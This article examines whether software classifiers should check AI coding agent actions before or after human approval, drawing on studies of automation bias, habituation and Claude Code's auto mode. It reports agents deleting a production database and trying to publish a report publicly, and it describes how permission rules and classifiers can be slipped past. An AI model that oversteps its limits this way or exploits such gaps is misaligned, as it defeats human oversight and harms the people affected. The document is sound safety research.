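# Machine checks before or after human approval: how the order affects human review of AI agent actions

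## The checks on an agent's action and why their order might matter

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages and sometimes spends money. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so most agents' actions must first pass one or more gates, which are checks by a person or by other software. A person's check is usually a permission prompt, a message in which the agent asks someone to approve one action. Many systems now put both kinds of gate on the same action, and somebody has to decide which comes first.

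In a test case from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a developer tells a coding agent to run a database migration (a change to the structure of a database) with the command `make migrate`. The command runs whatever is listed under "migrate" in a project file called the Makefile, and in this case that entry also deletes three tables. The researchers tested the command with auto mode, the software gate in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which judges an action from the text of the conversation and the command. The words "make migrate" don't mention deletion, and auto mode allowed the command, which deleted the tables.

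Wu and colleagues' test did not include a person. If a developer had to approve the command, the prompt would show `make migrate`, exactly what they had just asked for, and they would have to open the Makefile and read it to catch the problem. Knowing that software had already passed the command might make them more or less likely to do that, which raises the question of whether it would help to ask the developer first and run the software afterwards.

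In April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the whole production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The deletion was irreversible in the sense used here, which means that its effects could not be undone, or only at great cost.

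### The arrangements

In a machine-first order, the software checks the action before the person does. In a human-first order, the person decides before the software checks, or at least before seeing its verdict. The order doesn't determine what each reviewer sees or who makes the final decision, and designers have handled both in several ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | The migration request under it |
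|---|---|---|
| Filter | The software removes some cases, and the person sees only the rest | The software takes the command for a safe one and runs it; no prompt appears |
| Label | The person sees the case with the machine's verdict beside it | The prompt shows the command with a note that the software found no risk |
| Safety net | The software runs after the person has decided and asks for a second look | The developer approves; the software objects and asks again before anything runs |
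| Blind check | One reviewer judges without seeing the other's result | Developer and software judge separately, and the command needs both approvals |
| Escalation | The software passes a case that it has stopped, or is unsure of, to a person who may let it through | The software stops the command; the developer, who did want a migration, may release it |

Real systems mix these. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which rules first block dangerous actions outright, other rules then approve low-risk actions automatically, and a person reviews whatever remains. The person never sees the blocked actions, which don't happen, or the automatically approved ones, which go ahead without human review.

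### Why order should not matter, and when it does

In the simplest design, an action runs only if both the software and a person approve it. If each reviewer always judges a given action the same way, the order of the checks doesn't affect which actions run. Let S(a) be 1 if the software would approve action a and 0 if it would not, and let H(a) be the same for the person. The action runs only when S(a) × H(a) = 1, and the product is the same in either order. The order does affect cost, because the second reviewer sees only the actions that the first approved. Software checks cost less than human review, so running them first saves money, but it doesn't catch any more bad actions.

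The argument still holds when reviewers make mistakes. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the usual calculation, in which two inspectors who each find 70% of faults and work independently find 1 − 0.3² = 91% between them. Real pairs are rarely fully independent. A developer and a classifier who both read only the words "make migrate" will both miss the deletion because the text doesn't show it. In one of their test sets, Wu and colleagues paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that used an identical command, and software that judged from text tended to block both or neither. A person who sees only the text has the same difficulty telling them apart.

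Shared blind spots make a second check worth less than the 91% suggests, but they do so in both orders alike. The share of dangerous actions that get past two gates is s × h, where s is the share that the software misses and h is the share *of those* that the person misses too. Order matters for safety if it changes h. (It could also change s, if designers fed the person's approval to the software as evidence, but ordinarily a program does not relax because somebody has looked already.)

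Several things can change h. A person who reviews second may see the software's verdict, or know only that it gave one. The software may have removed some requests, so the person sees dangerous ones more or less often. The number of requests, and so the person's workload, may also have changed. These changes matter only because people respond to their circumstances, unlike the fixed reviewers in the argument.

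Letting the reviewer overrule the software breaks the argument even for a reviewer whose verdict never changes. If the reviewer can release an action that the software has stopped, only H(a) counts for that action. If the software instead checks last and has the final say, the action needs both approvals again. Changing the order therefore also changes the rule for combining the verdicts.

### Leaning on the other reviewer

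Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's verdict, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) credits the term to work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in aviation and monitoring work, people overlook problems that the automation fails to flag and act on its advice when the advice is wrong. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer who has to open a Makefile to check an agent's action also faces extra effort.

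When an action needs approval from both the software and the person, the prediction for a machine-first order is unfavorable, because the person's deference to the software can raise h but cannot lower it. Agreeing with a correct block adds no safety, since the command would not have run anyway, while agreeing with a mistaken pass lets a dangerous command run. When the person alone decides, a label can help, because a correct warning can alert someone who would have missed the danger.

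A developer can also infer a filter's verdict from the arrival of a prompt, even when the verdict isn't displayed. Under a strict filter, only actions that passed the check reach the developer, and a developer who knows this may be reassured. Under escalation, a prompt arrives because the check found a possible problem, so the same wording could reasonably make a developer more wary.

The obvious remedy for over-reliance on a machine's answer is to make people commit to their own answer before they see it. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that this reduces over-reliance, though people like and trust such designs less. In terms of gates, they were testing a human-first order.

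Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, and it doesn't depend on trusting any particular verdict. People pull less hard on a rope, and clap more quietly, when others are doing it with them. The effect grows when a partner performs well and when nobody can tell who contributed what, so a reliable machine partner seems likely to encourage it. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested for social loafing in people who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already inspected.

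The evidence on human partners is mixed. Cymek had people search blurred images, built to resemble mammograms, for a letter E hidden among noise and letter Fs. Participants had to move a small sharpening window over each image, so the experiment had a record of how much they inspected and for how long. In one experiment they worked in teams of two, and neither partner saw the other's marks. The partners did not loaf; both searched as much of the image, and for as long, as people working alone. The teams found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person and about 64% that two people working independently would have found between them.

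In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but were made by a script, which marked every target correctly for three quarters of the session and then stopped marking. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors 8.9. This difference does not establish that second inspectors were loafing, because people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not reliably different from 7.0. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of the nine remaining targets, and people working alone found 3.21. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. But Cymek also describes an earlier chemical-plant simulation in which people had two other jobs to do at the same time. There, second inspectors checked substantially less if they saw a reliable partner's verdicts, but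 not if the verdicts were hidden.

A developer who answers prompts in the middle of other work is closer to the person in the chemical plant. Loafing is therefore likely to be a problem for a machine-first order mainly when the software is good, its result is visible and the person is busy. The reverse order is not clearly better, since someone who knows that a machine check will follow also has a reason to ease off. However, Cymek's first inspectors, who expected a colleague to see their marks, did not ease off. They worked longer than those who inspected alone, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

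### When danger is rare

In an experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered displays that roughly imitated X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays held one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. The finding has worried radiologists and airport security staff ever since.

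The effect has held up. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity barely changed sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else. But it raised the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target, by 1.8 standard deviations. That is a large shift, though the true average may be lower because smaller studies reported the biggest shifts. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that searchers also look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Haste may explain part of it, because searchers who can take back their last answer catch some of their own misses, but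 a reviewer who approves an irreversible action doesn't have that chance.

All of this concerns pictures, so applying it to shell commands is a guess. I think it is a plausible one, because a reviewer who has stopped expecting danger would probably need stronger evidence to be convinced of it in either setting.

What the effect predicts for a machine-first order depends on which cases the software takes away. Suppose a filter leaves the person a share d of the dangerous requests and a share g of the harmless ones. Then

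odds of danger after the filter = odds of danger before it × d / g.

In the strict design, where the software only blocks, useful software blocks a larger share of dangerous requests than of harmless ones. So d is smaller than g, and dangerous requests become rarer among those the person sees. Better software makes them rarer still, and the person should then miss a larger share of those that remain. Automatic approval has the opposite effect because it removes harmless requests, so g falls below d and each remaining prompt is more likely to need careful review.

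Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because "correct, nothing there" keeps reminding them how rare targets are. A developer gets similar feedback each time an approved command runs and nothing breaks. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues later tried, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also brought more false alarms. This gives some support to the idea that more frequent targets keep people alert.

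### Too many prompts, and the case for a filter

Habituation means paying less attention to a prompt or alert after seeing many like it. It depends on how many prompts a person has seen, whereas the low-prevalence effect depends on the proportion that are dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, in submissions to a US government consultation, both named habituation as a core weakness of approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports something like it in a controlled test, in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

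Running the machine check first should help here if it reduces the number of prompts a person has to review. Labeling the prompts doesn't reduce that number, and a strict filter that blocks the occasional dangerous command and sends everything else on barely does. Automatic approval does reduce it, but then nobody sees the dangerous actions that the software wrongly approves.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that filtering an agent's actions before human review can be worthwhile, even though the reviewer then doesn't see all of them. A reviewer who is sent five hundred actions a day instead of five might be clicking without reading by the three-hundredth routine approval, and so approve a malicious command. Turan simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a set number of prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a floor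 of 20%. With a capacity of 25 prompts, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the software escalated everything, and 42% got through when it escalated 64% of actions. No people took part, and, as the paper says, the benefit of escalating less follows from the fatigue Turan wrote into the model. The simulation shows that a filter can help under these assumptions, but not whether it helps with real reviewers.

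*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to a test with real people. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group of 34 approved or refused all 18 actions. For another group of 44, a model checked the actions first, let eight harmless ones through and escalated the other ten, including all seven bad ones. This filter was about as favorable to reviewers as it could be, since it reduced the number of requests, missed no bad actions, and raised the share of requests that were bad from 39% to 70%.

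The second group, behind the filter, approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, and the group that saw everything approved 40.3%, so there is no sign of the predicted rise in refusals when people see a short, suspicious list. The six-point gap may be noise, because Yan's main comparisons set each group against a third one and not against each other. The second group did take longer over each prompt, about 12 seconds against 8 when average time is divided by the number of prompts. They may have been more careful, or the filter may have left them the requests that take longer to think about. A day of 18 actions is also too short for anyone to get properly tired, and Turan's argument relies largely on tiredness.

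### Measuring scrutiny

Scrutiny is how carefully a person reviews an action. Researchers measure it by how long the person takes, how much they inspect, and how many of the experimenter's planted faults they find. Time is the easiest of these to record and the easiest to misread. The computer-science paper *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. It would therefore have been wrong to infer carelessness from their speed or improvement from their confidence. How much a person inspects is more informative than time, though a person can open a file and take nothing in.

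The number that companies have to hand is the approval rate, and by itself it says very little. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, m the share of those that the reviewer lets through, and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p × m.

When p is small, the first term is much larger than the second. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a flawless reviewer approves 99% and a reviewer who never reads anything approves 100%. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This shows that people are willing to say no, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a routine command does, so we cannot tell from the difference whether they approve commands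 out of carelessness or because they are satisfied with them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that a run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Measuring m requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and the practical way to know is to plant them. Airports do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes doing the same for agents by inserting known errors into their output and counting how many the overseer misses. The catch rate on planted faults is the best of the three measures, but planting faults makes danger more common, and common danger is easier to spot. A reviewer who often meets planted faults may therefore do better than one who sees only real ones.

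## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the switch to a classifier first

Until August 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in the mode now called Manual. Claude, the model that drives the agent, could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file or running a shell command (an instruction to the operating system). In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the post that launched auto mode as a preview that March, Anthropic defends this default as safe but concedes that nobody could start a large task and walk away. Before it changed how Claude Code checks actions, Anthropic planted dangerous requests of its own.

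On August 14 auto mode became the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. In auto mode a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each action, does most of the reviewing the user used to do. Enterprise customers and people who pay through the API still start in Manual mode unless they change the setting, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

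### Approval by hand

Many users had stopped approving each action long before the default changed. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower than the first, because a Python program can do almost anything that a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Under the old default, then, rules that users had written themselves already filtered actions before a person reviewed them, and these rules often checked only the first word of a command.

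Users approved 93% of the prompts that did appear, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the launch version, and the rate later rose to the 97% mentioned above. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise, which could come from safer requests, less attentive users or a different way of counting. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of action prompts. Some of the plan rejections are probably ordinary editing, because the option for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change.

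The prompt may also fail to tell careful users what they need to know. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including both actual incidents and demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The way users approved actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 the user had let the agent run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. In one example, the user wanted to replace a word in a file. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked for approval of a single line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. Short commands can be just as opaque. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

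People post such reports because something has gone wrong, so the counts don't measure how often prompts mislead. But they show that reading the prompt more closely would not always have helped, just as reading `make migrate` would not have revealed the deletion. The damage was unrecoverable in 40% of the incidents and attacks for which Zhong and colleagues could establish the outcome.

### How auto mode decides

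Auto mode takes each action through a fixed order, and the first step that applies settles the matter.

1. Claude Code looks for a permission rule. A deny rule stops the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would permit any code at all, such as a blanket rule for Python, and keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for `npm test`.
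2. If no rule applies, Claude Code approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. There are exceptions for a few protected locations, including the agent's own configuration.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude learns of the refusal and tries another route, or asks the user. The user gets a notification and can find the action in a list of recent denials and have Claude try it again.
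5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. When the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

Any allowed action resets the count toward the limit of three, while the count toward the limit of twenty continues through the session. If Claude is running with no user present, nobody is asked to step in when it reaches either limit. The action doesn't run, and Claude keeps working.

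Suppose a developer asks Claude to tidy up a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project's code. Claude edits some files and runs the tests, and the first two steps let both through. It then tries to force-push, which overwrites the stored history of the code. The classifier should block this, because force-pushing is on its default list of actions to block and a general request to tidy up doesn't cover it. Claude might push the work to a new branch, which is normally allowed, or ask the developer. If the developer tells it to force-push this branch, the classifier treats that as consent, according to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode. The classifier blocks a few actions even with consent, such as sending secrets outside the company, and for those the developer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

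Anthropic describes a real case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the action, and the user was asked what to do instead.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the commands Claude has issued. It doesn't read the results of those commands or Claude's explanations, so neither can influence it directly, even if the results include text from a malicious web page. The launch version had two stages. The first was a fast pass with instructions to lean towards blocking. It missed 6.6% of dangerous actions in a set of 52 that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second pass then rechecked the blocked actions, which reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

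The miss rate could only go up, because the second pass can release a blocked action but can't stop one that the first pass allowed. Likewise, a person who sees only blocked actions can correct false alarms but can't catch anything the classifier missed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might have taken "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. The user knows what the request meant, and so can judge better than any model whether it covered the action. This is a reason to keep a person somewhere in the sequence, even if the classifier is far better at spotting dangerous commands.

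The limit of three blocks in a row matters because each new attempt is another chance to get through. If an agent tried three versions of the same harmful step, and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The true figure is probably lower, because versions of the same step will tend to get the same result.

Auto mode seldom uses both the classifier and human review on the same action. If the classifier allows an action, no person reviews it first. If an ask rule applies, the action goes to the person and skips the classifier. Only an action that the classifier blocks can get both checks, and when the fallback prompt appears, the person makes the final decision. In the first section's terms, auto mode is a filter that approves automatically and escalates some of what it blocks.

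An ask rule is the main way to require human approval for a particular action, but it is easy to get wrong because it matches the text of a command. A rule for commands that begin with `git push` doesn't catch `git -C <dir> push`, which also pushes code. That command goes to the classifier instead, and if the classifier allows it, it runs without human approval.

Users have chosen different points at which a person reviews the agent's actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a substitute that approved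 the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Anthropic's design instead sends a blocked action back to the agent first.

### One dangerous command in each session

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

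The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. In these sessions, as mentioned earlier, the share of commands the testers stopped fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

With 1,053 people, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way, which is too little to explain a gap of this size. The setting is a bigger problem, because the testers were working on unfamiliar code in an environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so they had little reason to refuse a command. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have noticed the dangerous command and reasonably decided it didn't matter there. On the other hand, they knew they were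 being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison, which it commissioned and published in its announcement of the new default. The announcement doesn't list the commands or give the rate at which people and the classifier refused harmless requests in the study. Without that rate, a high score is hard to interpret, because software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The launch version's false-block rate of 0.4% makes it unlikely that indiscriminate blocking explains the result, but that figure comes from the work of Anthropic employees, not from the testers' sessions.

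The study doesn't establish that habituation caused the fall from 17% to 5%, though the pattern fits. Each tester was shown one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through prompts without reading may reach the fiftieth sooner, which would make them more likely to be shown the command late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, or how many testers had passed 50 prompts by then.

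Even so, if real developers stopped four times as many of the commands as these testers did, they would still stop only 54%. The classifier therefore seems to do better than ordinary manual approval when the danger is plain from the text. The study doesn't cover commands like `make migrate`, whose text looks harmless, and auto mode let that one through.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use in May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, for something fully reversible in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database counted as 7. Among flagged sessions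 with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These were real projects with real consequences, unlike those in the testers' study. But users chose their own mode, and they may have chosen Manual for the riskiest work. The Gusto engineer does something like this when he leaves auto mode for production systems, and Anthropic recommends personally reviewing Claude's actions when they affect production. A session on a live database is more likely to end with a damaged database whichever mode is in use, so the comparison could make manual approval look worse than it is.

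The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the safety systems may not flag the two modes equally readily. If the systems raised more false alarms in auto mode, for instance, those harmless sessions would lower its percentage without making it any safer. Anthropic's figures are consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but they don't show how much.

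### What developers say about their own approvals

The testers had no stake in the code, unlike developers working on their own projects. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, while the default was changing. 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

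Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful when approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. The two tasks differ because a reviewer can return to finished code, while a permission prompt interrupts other work and requires the developer to predict what an action will do. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines changed, did report closer review for four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands.

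Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to skip close review. Of this group, 70% often approved something without it, against 43% of those who reported no such knowledge or concern. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and for how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and grow more casual. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to review requests less closely, rather than using the prompts to compensate.

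These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, and the survey can't distinguish that from carelessness. Wu, Wermke and colleagues hypothesize that review weakens as requests accumulate in a session, but leave testing this to later work.

The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported similarly mixed habits. Just under half of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two thirds did so for requests they didn't expect. Focusing on requests that look dangerous is reasonable, provided that the dangerous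 ones can be recognized that way.

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent work. *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, summarizes research that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic's interpretation, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience.

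That may be right, though the figures leave room for doubt. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the start. Automatic approval also lets a single turn contain many more actions, so interruptions in 9% of turns may not mean more interruptions per action. Either way, the change of strategy works poorly for irreversible actions, because a person has to interrupt before the action finishes, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

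### The prompts that still reach a person

Anthropic's studies compare a person with a classifier, and the surveys describe habits. None of them tests whether people review prompts more carefully when a classifier leaves them fewer to review, and no other published study of coding agents appears to test this either. Anthropic reports how often users approve prompts in general, but not how often they approve those that appear after the classifier blocks an action.

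How often a block leads to a prompt could greatly affect how many dangerous commands go ahead. In the testers' study, the classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands and blocked 937, of which people had approved 800. If every block had led to a prompt and people had answered as they did in the study, 116 + 800 = 916 commands would have gone ahead, or 87%, no better than the 86% that people let through on their own. If only one block in ten had led to a prompt, about 196 would have gone ahead, or 19%. Most of the benefit of auto mode therefore depends either on keeping blocked actions away from people or on people being much more careful with them than the testers were.

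Users may review fallback prompts more carefully because prompts are now unusual. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. A prompt that follows three blocks is also a warning in itself, but the warning may often be false because false blocks can cluster. If they were scattered, at the launch version's rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions to reach the limit of twenty. But Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, it can repeatedly block actions that involve a company server it doesn't recognize. Users who learn that this is the usual cause of fallback prompts have good reason to approve them quickly.

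Knowing that there is a classifier may also reassure people. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 55.1% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission when safeguards constrained risky actions, and three of the 18 interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment. Automation bias and social loafing would predict this, but these are self-reports, and nobody measured how the participants behaved.

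OpenAI's Codex has a similar arrangement. Codex works in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and it asks for approval when it needs to go outside those limits. In Auto-review mode, a second agent answers those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review, and each would have interrupted somebody under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

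A person who sees three requests in 10,000 actions is unlikely to tire of prompts, but no longer gets much practice at judging them. OpenAI gives that person less power than Anthropic does. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's product documentation, a user can approve a refused action for one more try, but the action then goes back to the reviewing agent, which considers the approval and can still refuse. One careless click is therefore less likely to let a dangerous action through in Codex, but the agent will sometimes overrule a user who was right. Neither company's software is a complete safeguard, since red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, have got dangerous actions past both.

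The closest study to the missing one is Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant. People who saw only the actions a filter passed on refused no more overreaching actions than people who saw everything. The filtered group approved six of the seven overreaching actions more often, including reading private messages (43% against 35%) and buying travel insurance that nobody had requested (50% against 35%).

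Yan also had a third group, of 35 people, who set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", much as a Claude Code user can, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, a higher rate than in either of the other groups. Part of the reason is that anyone who strongly objected to a kind of action could forbid it and never see a prompt. But even with those forbidden actions counted as refusals, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. People in the third group felt about as much in control as everyone else. Yan recruited extra people for this group alone after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

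## Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Psychologists have run a version of the missing experiment, using factory inspection instead of coding agents. In Berlin, Cymek and colleagues had students look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects. The robot made no mistakes for three quarters of the session and then missed five defects. The students saw every board regardless of what the robot had found, so its marks labeled defects but did not filter out any boards.

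### Five defects without a mark

Each student checked 320 pictures of boards in about 90 minutes, four at a time on screen. The pictures came in four blocks of 80, each with 24 defects, which were cracked capacitors, scratches or soldering faults. Of the 42 students in the final analysis, 22 worked alone and 20 worked after the robot. All of them first watched an industrial arm hold a webcam over a tray of boards, but the inspection was staged. The researchers had scripted the red marks that the robot group saw, which covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks and 19 of the 24 in the last. They told this group to find any defects the robot had missed and to remove any wrong marks.

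As in Cymek's later experiments, each picture was blurred except for a square, a fifth as wide as the picture, that the student moved with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of each board students uncovered and how long they took.

The robot made no difference on these measures. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, and both sped up as they learned the task, from about 19 seconds per picture in the first block to about 11 in the last two. But students working after the robot found an average of only 3.30 of the five defects that the robot missed, while students working alone found 4.23.

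Differences in coverage are too small to explain this. Average coverage was between 87.5% and 92%, which could account for a gap of about 0.2 defects at most if defects were equally likely to be anywhere on a board. The actual gap was 0.93, so some students must have moved the square over a defect without noticing it.

Cymek and colleagues describe this as looking but not seeing, and they cite two earlier studies. In one, people working with an automated assistant opened the information that would have exposed its mistake, but they missed it and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. In the other, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

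Measures of time and coverage can miss this kind of lapse because sweeping a square across a picture soon becomes routine, and students can keep doing it while their attention drifts. The averages also don't show how students divided their time within a board. A student who spends four of the eleven seconds confirming a red mark has seven left for everything else, but the record still shows eleven. The students didn't report a difference either, as both groups said they had worked hard, done well and felt responsible for the task. A log showing that a developer had the Makefile open for eleven seconds would be equally weak evidence of a careful review.

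### Other reasons for the misses

The evidence for this result is suggestive but thin. The groups differed by less than one defect per person. The reported p-value, the probability of a gap this large if the robot made no difference, is 0.029, which fits a one-sided test that counts only gaps in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers registered their prediction in advance, so a one-sided test is defensible. But students signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one about working with a robot and one about visual inspection, so the groups may have differed from the start. The formal comparisons of time and coverage also left out the last block, the only one with unmarked defects, though search times seem to have been similar there too.

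Even if the drop is real, social loafing may not be the cause. Students in the robot group were looking for defects the robot had missed, but in the 240 pictures before the last block, the robot had marked all 72 defects. Students working alone had found defects on about one board in four. The low-prevalence effect would predict more misses in the robot group even if its members were trying just as hard.

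The marks themselves may also have contributed. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, had 163 people look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background, without a partner. A third of the displays contained a T. Some participants saw a red circle that surrounded the T in 75% of those displays and a wrong letter in the rest. When the circle was in the wrong place, they found the T 42% of the time, compared with 63% for people who never saw circles. When a display had a circle but no T, they gave up after 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for people who never saw circles.

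So a mark that is usually right can make people search less thoroughly for what it misses, even when they have no teammate to rely on. In this experiment the difference did show up in the search times, perhaps because people could look anywhere and stop whenever they liked, without having to sweep a square across the picture.

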